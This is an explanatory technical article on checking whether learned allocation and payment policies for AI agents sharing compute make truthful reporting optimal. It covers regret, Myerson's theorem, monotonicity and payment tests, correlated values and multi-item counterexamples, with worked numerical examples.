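# Checking whether learned allocation and reward policies give AI agents a reason to report truthfully

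## What is checked, and what counts as a violation

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules for group decisions when participants hold private information and may lie about it. In an auction, for example, bidders report what an item is worth to them, and the rule determines who gets it and at what price. Designers look for rules under which nobody does better by lying. The same problem arises when AI agents acting for different owners compete for computing time, data or paid work, and a neural network decides who gets what. The network's rule is learned and not written down anywhere, so finding out whether an agent can gain by lying requires a check, which in turn requires a definition of a violation.

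Economists long derived such rules by hand. In 2002 Conitzer and Sandholm proposed computing a rule for each problem by linear programming, an approach now known as automated mechanism design. These linear programs grow exponentially with the number of agents and items. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019) needed 69 hours to solve one for two bidders and three items, even with only five possible values per item. Training a neural network for the same task took just over nine hours, and the learned rule left bidders less to gain by lying. Learned rules make automated mechanism design practical at scale but, according to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, they come with no guarantee of optimality.

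### A compute pool with strategic users

In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) study a pool of processors that several organisations share. Their agents submit tasks one at a time, and a trained policy must permanently accept or reject each task on arrival, without knowing what will come later. Only the task's owner knows its value, how long it will run and how many units of each resource it needs. The provider cannot measure the value, and it cannot verify the duration or the demand before it decides, so it has to act on what the agent reports.

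A policy of this sort typically learns by reinforcement learning. It tries out decisions in a simulator, receives the value of each accepted task as a reward, and shifts towards the decisions that brought more reward. All reports in the simulator are true. If long tasks there tend to be valuable, the policy may learn to favour tasks with long durations. This is harmless while the reported durations are true, but once owners choose what to report, they could overstate a task's duration to make it more likely to be accepted. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Stein, Ochal and colleagues (2020) describe this flaw in a simple linear policy and confirm experimentally that it occurs, especially early in learning.

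Suppose, for example, that the policy accepts a task when 0.5 × value + 0.2 × duration is at least 3, and charges a flat 1 for every accepted task. An agent has a task worth 4 that runs for 3 time slots. If it reports truthfully, the score is 2.6 and the policy rejects the task. If it claims 5 slots instead, the score is 3.0, the policy accepts the task, and the owner gains 4 − 1 = 3. The pool has then reserved two slots that nobody will use, and may have to reject a better task as a result.

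Overstating the value works just as well here. *FAIR-Compute* (2026), a roadmap for shared public research computing, says that users of those systems will likewise exaggerate once their priority depends on the urgency or value they declare.

### The terms, and a rule that passes

A *mechanism* is a pair of rules. The allocation rule turns the agents' reports into a decision about who gets what, and the payment rule turns the same reports into a charge for each agent. An agent's *type* is whatever it knows privately, which in the pool means value, duration and demand. Any report that differs from the type is a *misreport*. *Utility* is value minus payment. For the pool, Dehghan and colleagues write it, in slightly simpler notation, as

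$$u = x \cdot c \cdot v - p,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the policy accepts the task and 0 if not, $p$ is the payment, and $v$ is the true value. The factor $c$ is 1 if the reported duration and demand cover what the task really needs, and 0 otherwise. An owner who understates the duration may therefore get in cheaply, but pays for a task that never finishes. Note that $x$ and $p$ depend on the reports alone, while $v$ is the true value whatever the agent said.

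A mechanism is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DSIC) if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever its type and whatever the others report. Many authors call such a mechanism "truthful" or "strategyproof".

The textbook example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Let two agents value an hour of processor time at 0.8 and 0.4. If both bid honestly, the first wins, pays 0.4 and has a utility of 0.4. Any other bid above 0.4 gives it the same hour at the same price, because its own bid does not enter the price. With a bid below 0.4 it loses the hour and gets nothing. The second agent could win only by bidding above 0.8, and would then pay 0.8 for something worth 0.4 to it. Nothing in this depends on the particular numbers. Each agent in effect faces a price that the other one sets, and an honest bid buys exactly when the hour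 is worth more than that price. (Myerson's theorem of 1981 identifies the other single-item rules that work this way.)

*Bayesian incentive compatibility* (BIC) is a weaker condition. It requires truthful reporting to be best only on average over the others' types, and only if the others report truthfully. For example, in a variant of the auction, the higher bidder wins and pays half of its own bid, and each agent regards the other's value as equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the other agent bids truthfully, an agent with value $v$ that bids $b$ wins with probability $b$ and gains $v - b/2$ when it wins, so its expected gain is $b(v - b/2)$. This is largest at $b = v$, so the honest bid is best on average.

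With values of 0.8 and 0.4, the winner pays 0.4, as in the second-price auction. But if the first agent finds out that the other has bid 0.4, it can bid 0.41, pay 0.205 and keep 0.595 instead of 0.4. The variant is therefore not DSIC, although it is BIC.

A BIC guarantee depends on what the agents know about one another and on the assumed distribution of values being right. It may fail if agents can observe or guess each other's reports, or if the mix of tasks changes. Dütting and colleagues aim for DSIC because it is more robust, although most of the theoretical results they cite for settings with several items either establish only BIC or yield only approximately optimal mechanisms.

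Another condition is *individual rationality*, which requires that a truthful agent never end up worse off than if it had stayed out. This usually means that its utility never falls below zero. The condition is independent of truthfulness. If the second-price auction charged every bidder an extra 0.1 to enter, the fee would lower the utility of every bid equally, so truthful bidding would still be best. But the loser would end with a utility of −0.1 and would have been better off staying out.

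### Regret

DSIC is a yes-or-no property, and a trained network will rarely satisfy it exactly unless someone built it to. The usual measure of the shortfall is *regret*, the most that an agent could gain by misreporting. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned mechanisms, define it for agent $i$ as

$$\text{regret}_i(v) = \max_{\hat v_i}\, u_i(\hat v_i, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i}).$$

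Here $v_i$ is the agent's true type, $\hat v_i$ ranges over every report it could make, and $v_{-i}$ is the other agents' reports, held fixed in both terms. Both utilities use the agent's true type. Regret cannot be negative because the true type is one of the possible reports.

In the second-price auction above, both agents have a regret of 0. Under the half-price variant, the first agent's best lie is to bid barely above 0.4. This leaves it with just under 0.6, compared with 0.4 if it bids honestly, so its regret is 0.2. (Strictly, the gain can get arbitrarily close to 0.2 without reaching it.) The rejected task in the compute pool had a regret of 3. In the pool, the "others" are only the agents that came earlier, because each decision is final before the next task arrives.

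A mechanism is DSIC if regret is zero for every agent, every type and every set of reports by the others. Researchers generally train on and publish an average instead. Dütting and colleagues use *expected* regret, the mean over sets of values drawn from the assumed distribution, and note that their auctions are DSIC exactly when this mean is zero, provided that the distribution covers all possible values. A small positive mean is much harder to interpret. An average of 0.005 may mean that every agent could gain 0.005 by lying, which hardly anyone would bother to pursue, or that one agent in a hundred could gain 0.5. The regret formula also takes a maximum over possible lies, so in practice a program has to search for the best one and, as An and Du caution, may not find it.

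*Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026), which deals with agents competing for compute, uses "regret" with the opposite of its usual sign, to mean the utility that an agent loses by misreporting. A value of 0.0858 for agents that halved their reported valuations therefore means that they lost utility by misreporting, as a designer would hope.

The experiment charged each agent the loss that its presence imposed on the others, a rule that reduces to the second-price auction when there is a single item. In two of the test settings, no lie gained more than rounding error. In another, with 90 agents and the pool at full capacity, the mean gain from lying was 0.151 under the same payment rule. The difference came from the allocation, which must be exactly optimal for these payments to keep agents honest. Combining a textbook payment rule with a learned allocation that is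 only approximately optimal is therefore likely to reward lying too.

Zero regret does not by itself show that a policy works well. Dehghan and colleagues trained a network with no restriction on how the reports could influence its decisions, and searched for profitable lies during training. At the worst checkpoint (a saved snapshot of the network), they found a profitable lie in 43% of the states they examined, and mean regret on that stream of tasks peaked at 0.351 of the largest possible value. After training, the same search found none, because the network now accepted every task that fitted and charged nothing, which left agents nothing to gain by lying. This first come, first served policy achieved 89.1% of an upper bound on what the pool could deliver, compared with 97.8% for the network they had designed to be truthful.

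### Revenue or welfare

A rule can be truthful but useless, so a policy must also be judged by what its operator wants from it. *Revenue* is the sum of the payments. *Welfare* is the total true value that the agents obtain from the allocation. Payments are excluded from welfare because they only move money from one party to another. A company that sells cloud computing will mostly care about revenue, and Dütting and colleagues train their auctions to maximise it. A university or public body that shares out its own machines will want welfare. Dehghan and colleagues choose welfare because their provider is allocating a shared resource.

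Welfare and revenue can differ even with only two bidders. If they value the hour at 0.8 and 0.4, the second-price auction yields a welfare of 0.8 and a revenue of 0.4. Adding a minimum price of 0.5 raises revenue to 0.5 and leaves welfare at 0.8. But if the higher value is 0.45, the minimum price leaves the hour unsold, and welfare falls from 0.45 to 0. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy with or without the minimum price, so a test for truthfulness would not distinguish the two auctions.

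The same is true of trained policies, on a larger scale. On the stream of tasks mentioned above, Dehghan and colleagues' truthful network reached 97.8% of the welfare bound, and a truthful linear policy reached 93.8%. The payments the network collected came to more than 94% of the welfare it generated, while the linear policy's came to about a third. The difference between the two would be huge for a commercial seller but modest for a university, which might even prefer the linear policy if it would rather leave the money with its departments.

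Whichever objective applies, the published score is calculated as if reports were honest. During training, the policy earns the *reported* value of each task it accepts. If an owner reports a value of 9 for a task worth 1, the provider records a welfare of 9, so recorded welfare rises as owners exaggerate more.

### Reports and effort

Regret compares one report with another, so it doesn't measure whether an agent does poor work after reporting honestly. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) describes how economists distinguish three kinds of problem. Two involve hidden information: mechanism design, where the less informed party makes the decision, and signalling, where the informed party makes the move. Contract theory deals with *hidden action*, where one party pays another for work and can observe the result but not the effort behind it.

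AI agents that work for pay belong under this last heading. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that produces marketing content for a brand. AI providers usually charge by subscription or per token (a fragment of text), so the brand's payment does not depend on how well the campaign does.

Suppose the agent's owner receives a flat fee of 2, and careful work costs the owner 1 in computing time while careless work costs nothing. The owner then keeps 2 if the agent works carelessly and only 1 if it works carefully. The agent reports nothing, so a search for profitable lies would find none, but the brand would still get careless work.

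The check here compares the agent's possible actions by the expected payment for each, minus its cost to the agent. If shirking leaves the agent better off than doing the work, the payment scheme fails, and the usual remedy is a contract that ties pay to results. Some policies need both checks, because an agent that quotes its costs for a job and then does the job can inflate the quote, skimp on the work, or do both.

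## The single-item standard and how to test a policy against it

When an agent's type is a single number, such as the worth of an hour of processor time to its owner, we can test a policy for truthfulness exactly, without searching for profitable lies. The test goes back to *Optimal Auction Design*, in which Myerson (1981) asked how a seller with one object and several possible buyers could earn the most when only the buyers know what the object is worth to them. The part of his answer about truthfulness applies to any rule, including one that a university trains for welfare rather than revenue.

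### Myerson's theorem

When the other agents' reports are fixed, an agent that reports $b$ receives $x(b)$ and pays $p(b)$. For a single item, $x(b)$ is 0 or 1, or a probability if the rule allocates the item randomly. For a divisible resource, it is the agent's share. An agent with true value $v$ has utility $v \cdot x(b) - p(b)$.

Payments that make honesty the best report exist exactly when $x$ is *monotone*, meaning that a higher report never gets the agent less. The allocation then determines the payments as well:

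$$p(b) = p(0) + b\,x(b) - \int_0^b x(z)\,dz.$$

The designer can choose only $p(0)$, the charge for reporting zero. Setting it to zero ensures individual rationality.

The proof compares two lies. Let $U(s)$ and $U(t)$ be the utilities of honest agents with values $s < t$. If the agent with value $t$ reports $s$, it gets the same share at the same charge as an honest agent with value $s$, but the share is worth $(t-s)\,x(s)$ more to it. This lie must not pay, and neither must the opposite one, so

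$$(t-s)\,x(s) \;\le\; U(t) - U(s) \;\le\; (t-s)\,x(t).$$

It follows that $x(s) \le x(t)$, so $x$ is monotone. Letting $s$ approach $t$ in the inequalities also shows that utility grows at the rate $x$. An honest agent's utility is therefore the area under $x$ up to its value, and it pays the rest of what its allocation is worth to it. Conversely, if $x$ is monotone and the payments follow the formula, an agent that reports $b$ instead of $v$ loses the area between the curve $x$ and the level $x(b)$ over the range from $b$ to $v$, which is never negative.

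If the rule never randomizes, $x$ jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold, and the formula reduces to the *critical payment*, the lowest report with which the winner would still have won. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2010) state the theorem in this form in *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*. In the second-price auction, the threshold is the other agent's bid.

Myerson's own version averages over the others' values, so it concerns BIC. The half-price auction of the previous section satisfies the averaged payment formula but not the DSIC one. Against an honest opponent, an agent that bids $b$ expects to pay $b^2/2$, which matches the formula's $b \cdot b - b^2/2$. But when the opponent's bid is fixed at 0.4, the formula requires a payment of 0.4 for every winning bid, while the auction charges half the winning bid. A check for DSIC must therefore hold the others' reports fixed.

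### Virtual values and the best auction for the seller

Since the allocation determines the payments, a seller only has to choose the allocation. Suppose that an agent's value has distribution function $F$ (the probability of a value of at most $v$) and density $f$. A price of $r$ then earns $r(1-F(r))$ on average. This equals the average, over all values from $r$ upwards and counting lower ones as zero, of

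$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)},$$

which Myerson's successors call the *virtual value*. The subtracted term reflects the cost of a lower price. To sell to an agent with value $v$ as well, the seller has to charge less to every agent with a higher value. Expected revenue is the expected virtual value of the winners, provided that an agent with the lowest possible value ends up with zero utility. The seller should therefore give the item to the agent with the highest virtual value and keep it if all of them are negative.

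For values uniform on [0,1], $\varphi(v) = 2v - 1$. An agent with a value of 0.8 has a virtual value of 0.6, and one with 0.4 has −0.2. Virtual values turn positive at 1/2, so with two such bidders the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve (a minimum price) of 1/2. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Optimal Auctions*, work out the revenue for any reserve $R$. With probability $R^2$ neither bid reaches it and the seller earns nothing. With probability $2R(1-R)$ one bid does, and the item sells at $R$. Otherwise it sells at the lower bid, which is then $(1+2R)/3$ on average. The total is

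$$\frac{1 + 3R^2 - 4R^3}{3},$$

or 1/3 without a reserve and 5/12 at $R = 1/2$. The extra revenue costs welfare, because the item stays unsold one time in four, and expected welfare falls from 0.667 to 0.583.

The revenue-maximizing auction doesn't always give the item to the highest bidder. If one agent's value is uniform on [0,1] and another's is uniform on [0,2], their virtual values are $2v-1$ and $2v-2$. With values of 0.8 and 1.2, the agent with 0.8 wins and pays 0.7, the report at which its virtual value would equal the other agent's. A tester who sees this hasn't found a violation, because both agents still do best by reporting their true values.

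All of this requires the virtual value to rise with the value, which Myerson calls *regularity*. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) plots a distribution that is not regular. About 72% of its values lie between 0.2 and 0.4, only 7% between 0.4 and 0.8, and 17% above 0.8. A value of 0.39 has a virtual value of about 0.31, while 0.5 has about −0.16. A seller who followed these virtual values would sell to a lone bidder that reported 0.39 but not to one that reported 0.5, so an agent with a value of 0.5 would report 0.39.

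Myerson's remedy, *ironing*, replaces the virtual value over such a stretch with its average, which here is a little over 0.1 for every value from about 0.29 to 0.8. All reports within the stretch are then treated the same, and the allocation is monotone again. As Shah notes in lecture slides, the resulting auction also earns the most revenue of any BIC mechanism, so requiring DSIC loses the seller no revenue in this setting.

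### Two tests, and a rule that fails one of them

A tester can use the theorem to check two things in a learned policy. For both, the tester holds the other agents' reports fixed, raises one agent's report from zero to the maximum in small steps, and records what that agent gets and pays at each step.

The monotonicity test requires that the allocation never fall as the report rises. If it falls anywhere, no payment rule can make the policy truthful, so the allocation has to change.

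For the payment test, the tester subtracts $b\,x(b) - \int_0^b x(z)\,dz$ from the recorded charge. The remainder must be the same for every report. If it varies, the operator can keep the allocation and replace the payments. As long as the allocation is monotone, no agent can gain more by lying than the difference between the largest and smallest remainders.

Suppose a policy has learned to divide a pool of processor time between two agents in proportion to their bids, and charges each agent its bid times its share. One agent values the whole pool at 0.8, and the other bids 0.4. If the first agent bids $b$, its share is $b/(b+0.4)$ and its utility is $(0.8-b)\,b/(b+0.4)$. An honest bid of 0.8 gives it zero utility, because it pays what its share is worth to it. Its best bid is about 0.293, which gives it a utility of about 0.214.

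The share rises with the bid, so the policy passes the monotonicity test. It fails the payment test, because the formula gives

$$p(b) = \frac{b^2}{b+0.4} - b + 0.4 \ln\frac{b+0.4}{0.4},$$

which is about 0.173 at a bid of 0.8, where the policy charges 0.533. The table compares the two charges for an agent whose true value is 0.8.

| Bid | Share | Charge: bid × share | Utility | Charge: integral | Utility |
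|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.293 | 0.423 | 0.124 | 0.214 | 0.051 | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.077 | 0.323 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.667 | 0.533 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.361 |
| 1.0 | 0.714 | 0.714 | −0.143 | 0.215 | 0.356 |

With the new charge, the honest bid is best and the allocation is the same as before. If the other agent's value is 0.4 and both are honest, the new charges add up to 0.23, compared with 0.667 for the old ones. But the operator would not have collected 0.667 under the old charges, because both agents would have bid less.

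Myerson's payments also avoid the problem in the experiment on agent service markets, where lying became profitable once the allocation fell short of the exact optimum. The integral works for any monotone allocation, however far from optimal. But to compute it, the operator has to run the policy on reports that nobody made. For a single item without lotteries, a few dozen trial reports are enough to locate the threshold very precisely. For a divisible resource, the operator needs the whole allocation curve up to the actual report.

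A sweep of this kind can prove that a policy fails, but it can't prove that the policy passes, because it can miss a dip between two steps and covers only those of the other agents' reports that the tester tried.

### What the standard takes for granted

The assumption most likely to fail for a compute policy is that an agent's type is a single number. The pool in the previous section accepted a task if 0.5 × value + 0.2 × duration came to at least 3. For a task of 3 slots, the lowest winning value is 4.8, so the critical payment is 4.8 instead of the flat charge of 1. With that payment, no agent gains by misreporting its value. But an agent that reports 5 slots faces a threshold of only 4. If its task is worth 5 and really takes 3 slots, it pays 4.8 when it reports honestly and 4 when it overstates the duration. The policy now passes both tests for value, but an agent can still gain 0.8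 by misreporting duration.

An agent that wants several different items has more than one number to report. Nobody has found a general formula for the best auction in that case, as Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) point out in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*.

Utility must also be linear in money, and a hard budget breaks this. Suppose an agent values the hour at 0.8 but can spend only 0.3, and the highest competing bid is 0.4. If it bids honestly in a second-price auction, it wins the hour but cannot pay the 0.4 it owes, so it would rather have bid 0.3 and lost.

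The theorem also applies only to a single round. If the provider uses today's bids to set tomorrow's reserve price, an agent that expects to return has a reason to bid low today, even though today's auction is truthful on its own. Tasks that arrive one after another need separate treatment for the same reason.

Two further assumptions, that agents' values are independent and that the seller knows their distribution, matter for revenue but not for truthfulness once the tester holds the others' reports fixed. Myerson points out that the payment formula does not contain the density, so the auction stays truthful even if the seller has the distribution wrong. The seller may still lose a lot of money. If the two bidders' values are really uniform on [0, 0.6] and the seller keeps the reserve of 1/2, revenue is about 0.154, compared with 0.2 without a reserve and 0.25 with the optimal reserve.

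Myerson makes an exception for goods of uncertain quality, such as a dataset that each agent has inspected only in part. An agent that learned the others' estimates would revise its own value. The payments have to include these revisions, and an error in estimating them can give agents a reason to lie.

### Correlated values

Agents' values are often correlated, even when only one item is for sale. For instance, agents bidding for processor time at the end of a quarter may all have urgent work, or one agent's low value may be a sign that its competitor's is high. The obvious extension of Myerson's auction recomputes each agent's virtual value given the others' bids and sells to the agent with the highest virtual value. This greedy rule may not be monotone when values are correlated.

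For example, suppose 17 past auctions between agents A and B represent the distribution of values. With A's value listed first, the values were (1, 3) in ten auctions, (1, 2) in four, (2, 2) in two, and (3, 2) in one. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos replace the virtual value with the *marginal profit*, which is the extra revenue from also selling to an agent at a given value, or zero if there is none.

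In the seven auctions where B bid 2, a price of 3 for A would have earned 3 in total, a price of 2 would have earned 6, and a price of 1 would have earned 7. Selling to A when its value is 2 therefore adds 3 to revenue, and selling to it when its value is 1 adds another 1.

B's marginal profit depends on what A bids. When A's value is 1, B's is usually 3. A price of 3 for B earns 30 and a price of 2 earns only 28, so selling to B when its value is 2 adds nothing. When A's value is 2, B's value is always 2, and selling to B adds 4.

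The greedy rule thus gives the item to A if A bids 1 and B bids 2 (a marginal profit of 1 against 0), but to B if both bid 2 (4 against 3). A loses the item by raising its bid. If A's value is 2, it does better by claiming 1, and no payment rule can prevent this.

Ironing does not help either. Guo and colleagues explain that averaging over a stretch of values is sound only if an agent wins on all of the stretch or none of it. When values are correlated, an agent that moves its bid within the stretch also changes the others' virtual values, and so may win on only part of it.

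Myerson offers a different solution, using an example in which each of two bidders values the object at 10 or 100, and their values agree two times out of three. If both claim 100, one of them buys at 100. If only one does, it buys at 100, and the other pays 30 and gets nothing. If both claim 10, one receives 15 in money and the other receives 5 and the object. In effect, a bidder that claims 10 must accept a side bet on the other's value. An honest bidder breaks even on this bet on average, but a liar can expect to lose as much on it as it would gain from the lower price. The seller earns 70 on average, the entire value of the object.

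This auction is BIC, but it would fail this reference's checks. If a bidder with a value of 100 knows the other will claim 10, it gets 0 by being honest and 60 on average by also claiming 10. An honest bidder with a value of 10 can lose 30, so it would sometimes have been better off staying out. Myerson adds that the auction has a second equilibrium in which both bidders always claim 10. If the seller may never pay the bidders, the most it can earn is 66⅔, which it gets by asking for 100.

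Papadimitriou and Pierrakos therefore require the auction to be deterministic, DSIC and individually rational. For two bidders, they find the best such auction in time that grows with the cube of the number of possible value pairs. For three or more, they show that the problem is NP-hard, even if the auction only has to be within about 0.05% of the optimum. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The proof doesn't rule out looser guarantees, and it concerns the worst case, so a method may still come close to the optimum on most distributions. Allowing lotteries makes the problem much easier. Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2010), in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy*, compute the best randomised auction efficiently, although honesty is then best only on average over the lottery.

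### A network small enough to verify

Guo and colleagues train a neural network to imitate the greedy rule for the deterministic problem. The network takes the $n$ bids as input and has $n+1$ outputs, one for each bidder and one for keeping the item, and the highest output determines the allocation. It has only two hidden layers of 20 units each. It is trained on bids sampled from the distribution and learns to favour the bidder with the highest marginal profit. They use no payment network because the allocation determines the payments.

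The greedy rule is rarely monotone on the distributions tested, but the network trained to imitate it often is. Most of the greedy rule's violations occur in small, isolated regions where the wrong bidder wins, and a network of this size cannot reproduce such fine detail.

They then verify monotonicity exactly. Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the whole network is linear, so a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) can represent it with one yes-or-no variable per unit. The program searches for bids at which bidder $i$ wins but would lose to $j$ after raising its own bid, and maximises the size of the raise. If the largest raise is zero, or no such bids exist, for every pair of $i$ and $j$, the network is monotone at every possible combination of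 bids, not only those tested. Networks for several items need a different verification, because monotonicity no longer determines whether bidders have a reason to report truthfully.

If the program finds a violation, Guo and colleagues usually retrain from a new random start. On their randomly generated distributions, at least six in ten runs passed the check without a fix. They can also add the violating bids to the training with a heavy penalty. As a last resort, they repair the rule at the time of sale. Another program takes the others' bids as given and finds the highest bid at which the tentative winner would still lose. That bid becomes the tentative winner's minimum price, and a tentative winner that bid less does not get the item. The repaired rule is monotone for any network. They then raise the price further where this increases expected revenue, which keeps the rule monotone.

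They tested the method on 65 distributions: 40 random ones, 7 built from magic squares, 12 designed to be difficult, 3 taken from real markets and 3 defined by smooth formulas. The table shows how far average revenue fell short of an upper bound. The RegretNet results are for a version of Dütting and colleagues' network that Guo and colleagues made exactly truthful using their own verification.

| Distributions | Small network | Truthful RegretNet | Second price, best reserve | Myerson, ignoring correlation |
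|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders (17) | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 bidders (10) | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 5 bidders (10) | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Real markets, 2 bidders (3) | 2.0% | not reported | 22% | 30% |

The upper bound is the revenue that the greedy rule would earn if everyone were honest. No truthful auction can reach it unless the greedy rule is monotone. In the 17 auctions between A and B, the bound is 38, but the best truthful rule without lotteries earns 37, a gap of 2.6%. One rule that earns 37 sells to A at 1 whenever B bids 2 and to B at 3 otherwise. Apart from simulation error, the gaps in the table therefore overstate how much revenue each method loses compared with the best truthful auction.

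Comparing the network's 0.26% with 2.7% for the "best baseline" somewhat overstates the network's advantage. The comparison leaves out the older automated mechanism design approach, which rounds bids to multiples of 0.01 and solves for the best auction directly. With two bidders this takes seconds, and the revenues Guo and colleagues list for it imply an average gap of about 0.14%. They exclude it because it cannot handle three bidders, so the network is mainly useful with three or more. RegretNet also learned only from samples, while the small network needs the exact distribution, and Guo and colleagues say they did little to tune RegretNet.

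The results on real data are encouraging, but some rest on little evidence. The eBay distribution comes from 13 auctions in which the same two people bid. All three distributions consist of bids from existing markets, which may differ from the bidders' true values. On the electricity data, where one bidder's offers were always far above the other's, the network's gap was about 5%.

Two of the difficult distributions, which a separate optimisation had produced to make the greedy rule as misleading as possible, did require the full procedure. Over 100 training runs on each, the best revenues from networks that were monotone without correction were 0.435 and 0.452. With penalties and repair, the best revenues were 0.444 and 0.463.

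Guo and colleagues also suggest auditing mechanisms in general by training a small network to imitate the rule and then verifying the network. This would be risky for a policy already in use, because a pass applies only to the imitation. In their experiments, the greedy rule violates monotonicity but its imitation passes. An operator could replace the original policy with the verified network, but if the original stays in use, it has to pass verification itself.

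## Which single-item results fail with several items

A compute provider often allocates several things at once, such as processor time, memory and access to a dataset, so each agent has several values to report. Myerson's theorem does not cover such agents. Some of its consequences have counterparts for several items, but others are false, and a tester who relied on those would wrongly flag truthful policies or pass untruthful ones. Unless stated otherwise, valuations below are *additive*, meaning that a set of items is worth the sum of its items' values.

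### Monotone in every item, but not truthful

Hold the other agents' reports fixed. An agent that reports values $w = (w_1, \dots, w_m)$ gets item $j$ with probability $x_j(w)$ and pays $p(w)$. If its true values are $v$, its honest utility is $U(v) = v \cdot x(v) - p(v)$, where $v \cdot x$ stands for $v_1x_1 + \dots + v_mx_m$. Honesty is at least as good as reporting $w$ when

$$U(v) \;\ge\; U(w) + (v - w)\cdot x(w).$$

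For a fixed $w$, the right-hand side is a linear function of $v$ that touches $U$ at $w$ and never rises above it. Because this is true at every $w$, $U$ is convex, and $x(w)$ is its gradient (its slope in each direction) at $w$. Rochet showed in the 1980s that the converse also holds. If $U$ is any convex function with slopes between 0 and 1, an agent cannot gain by lying when the slopes are used as the allocation $x(v)$ and the payment is $v \cdot x(v) - U(v)$. Ben Moshe, Hart and Nisan (2022) state the result for a single buyer in *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods*, and it applies to each agent in a larger auction once the others' reports are fixed.

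A convex function is also the upper envelope of a set of linear functions. Here, each linear function represents an offer of some probabilities of getting the items at a given price. Every truthful rule therefore amounts to a *menu* from which the agent receives the offer that is best for it. The menu may depend on the other agents' reports but not on the agent's own. This is why some networks learn the menu directly.

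With one item, convexity means that the slope $x$ never falls, which is Myerson's monotonicity. Hart and Reny (2015) point out in *Maximal revenue with multiple goods* that, with several items, convexity still implies that raising the report for an item never lowers the chance of getting that item. A sweep over one report at a time can therefore still prove that a policy fails, but passing the sweep proves much less.

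Suppose a policy gives an agent item 1 with probability equal to its report for item 2, and never gives it item 2. Raising the report for item 1 has no effect on the chance of getting item 1, and the chance of getting item 2 is always zero, so the policy passes the sweep for both items. If agents report truthfully, type (1, 0) gets nothing and pays $a$, while type (0, 1) gets item 1, which is worthless to it, and pays $b$. The first type gains by claiming to be the second unless $b$ is at least $a + 1$, and the second gains by claiming to be the first unless $b$ is at most $a$, so no prices can prevent both lies. Whatever the prices are, the gains from the two lies sum to 1, so at least one of the types has a regret of at least 0.5.

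Comparing types two at a time would have caught this violation, but it doesn't catch all of them. Take three types:

| True values | Chance of item 1 | Chance of item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3/4 |
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1/4 |

Prices can keep any two of these types honest, but no prices keep all three honest. The type (1, 0) must pay at least as much as (0, 0), or (0, 0) would imitate it. The type (1, 1) must pay at least 3/4 more than (1, 0), or (1, 0) would claim to be (1, 1) to get the better allocation. But (1, 1) can pay at most 1/2 more than (0, 0), or it would claim to value nothing. An and Du call the general condition by its usual name, *cyclic monotonicity*. If each type in a cycle of any length claims to be the next, the payments cancel out, and the remaining gains must add up to at most zero.

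The payment formula does carry over, with the integral taken along the straight line from a report of zero:

$$p(v) = p(0) + v\cdot x(v) - \int_0^1 v \cdot x(tv)\,dt.$$

A tester can look for violations using this integral, which gives, up to a constant, the utility from honest reporting that any truthful payments would have to produce. If the integral is higher at the midpoint of two types than the average of its values at those types, it isn't convex, and no payments can make the allocation truthful. For the policy that gives out item 1 according to the report for item 2, the integral is $v_1v_2/2$, which is 0 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.125 halfway between them. If the integral is convex, the tester must still check that its slopes match the allocation.

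### Selling two items to one buyer

Myerson's auction maximizes expected revenue from selling a single item, but running it separately for each of several items generally does not maximize their total expected revenue. In the standard example, one buyer has independent values for two items, each uniform on [0,1]. The best price for each item sold separately is 1/2. Each item then sells half the time, so the two together earn 0.5 on average.

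The seller could instead offer only the pair. At a price $P$ of at most 1, the buyer declines with probability $P^2/2$, so revenue is $P(1 - P^2/2)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.544 at $P = \sqrt{2/3}$, about 0.816. Bundling helps because a high value for one item can make up for a low value for the other. A buyer with values of 0.45 and 0.45 would refuse both items at 1/2 each but would buy the pair at 0.816.

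Manelli and Vincent showed in 2006 that the best rule offers either item for 2/3 and the pair for $(4 - \sqrt 2)/3$, about 0.862.

| Offer | Buys nothing | Buys one item | Buys both | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item at 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Only the pair, at 0.816 | 33% | – | 67% | 0.544 | 0.819 |
| One item at 0.667, the pair at 0.862 | 33% | 13% | 54% | 0.549 | 0.804 |

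The single-item offers in the last row attract buyers with values such as 0.75 and 0.02, who would refuse the pair at either price. Even for this case, the known proofs of optimality are complicated, according to *A Tale of Two Monopolies* (2025). For most other distributions nobody knows the optimum, so a tester usually has no formula to compare a policy's revenue against.

### Lotteries and long menus

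A seller with one item and one buyer never needs a lottery. Hart and Reny explain why this fails with two items, using the example of a buyer whose values are (1, 0), (0, 2) or (3, 3) with equal probability. The table compares the best rule with two alternatives that have no lottery.

| Buyer's values | Best rule | Item 1 sold outright | Item 1 not sold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | half a chance of item 1, pays 0.5 | item 1, pays 1 | nothing |
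| (0, 2) | item 2, pays 2 | item 2, pays 2 | item 2, pays 2 |
| (3, 3) | both, pays 5 | both, pays 4 | both, pays 5 |
| Average revenue | 2.5 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

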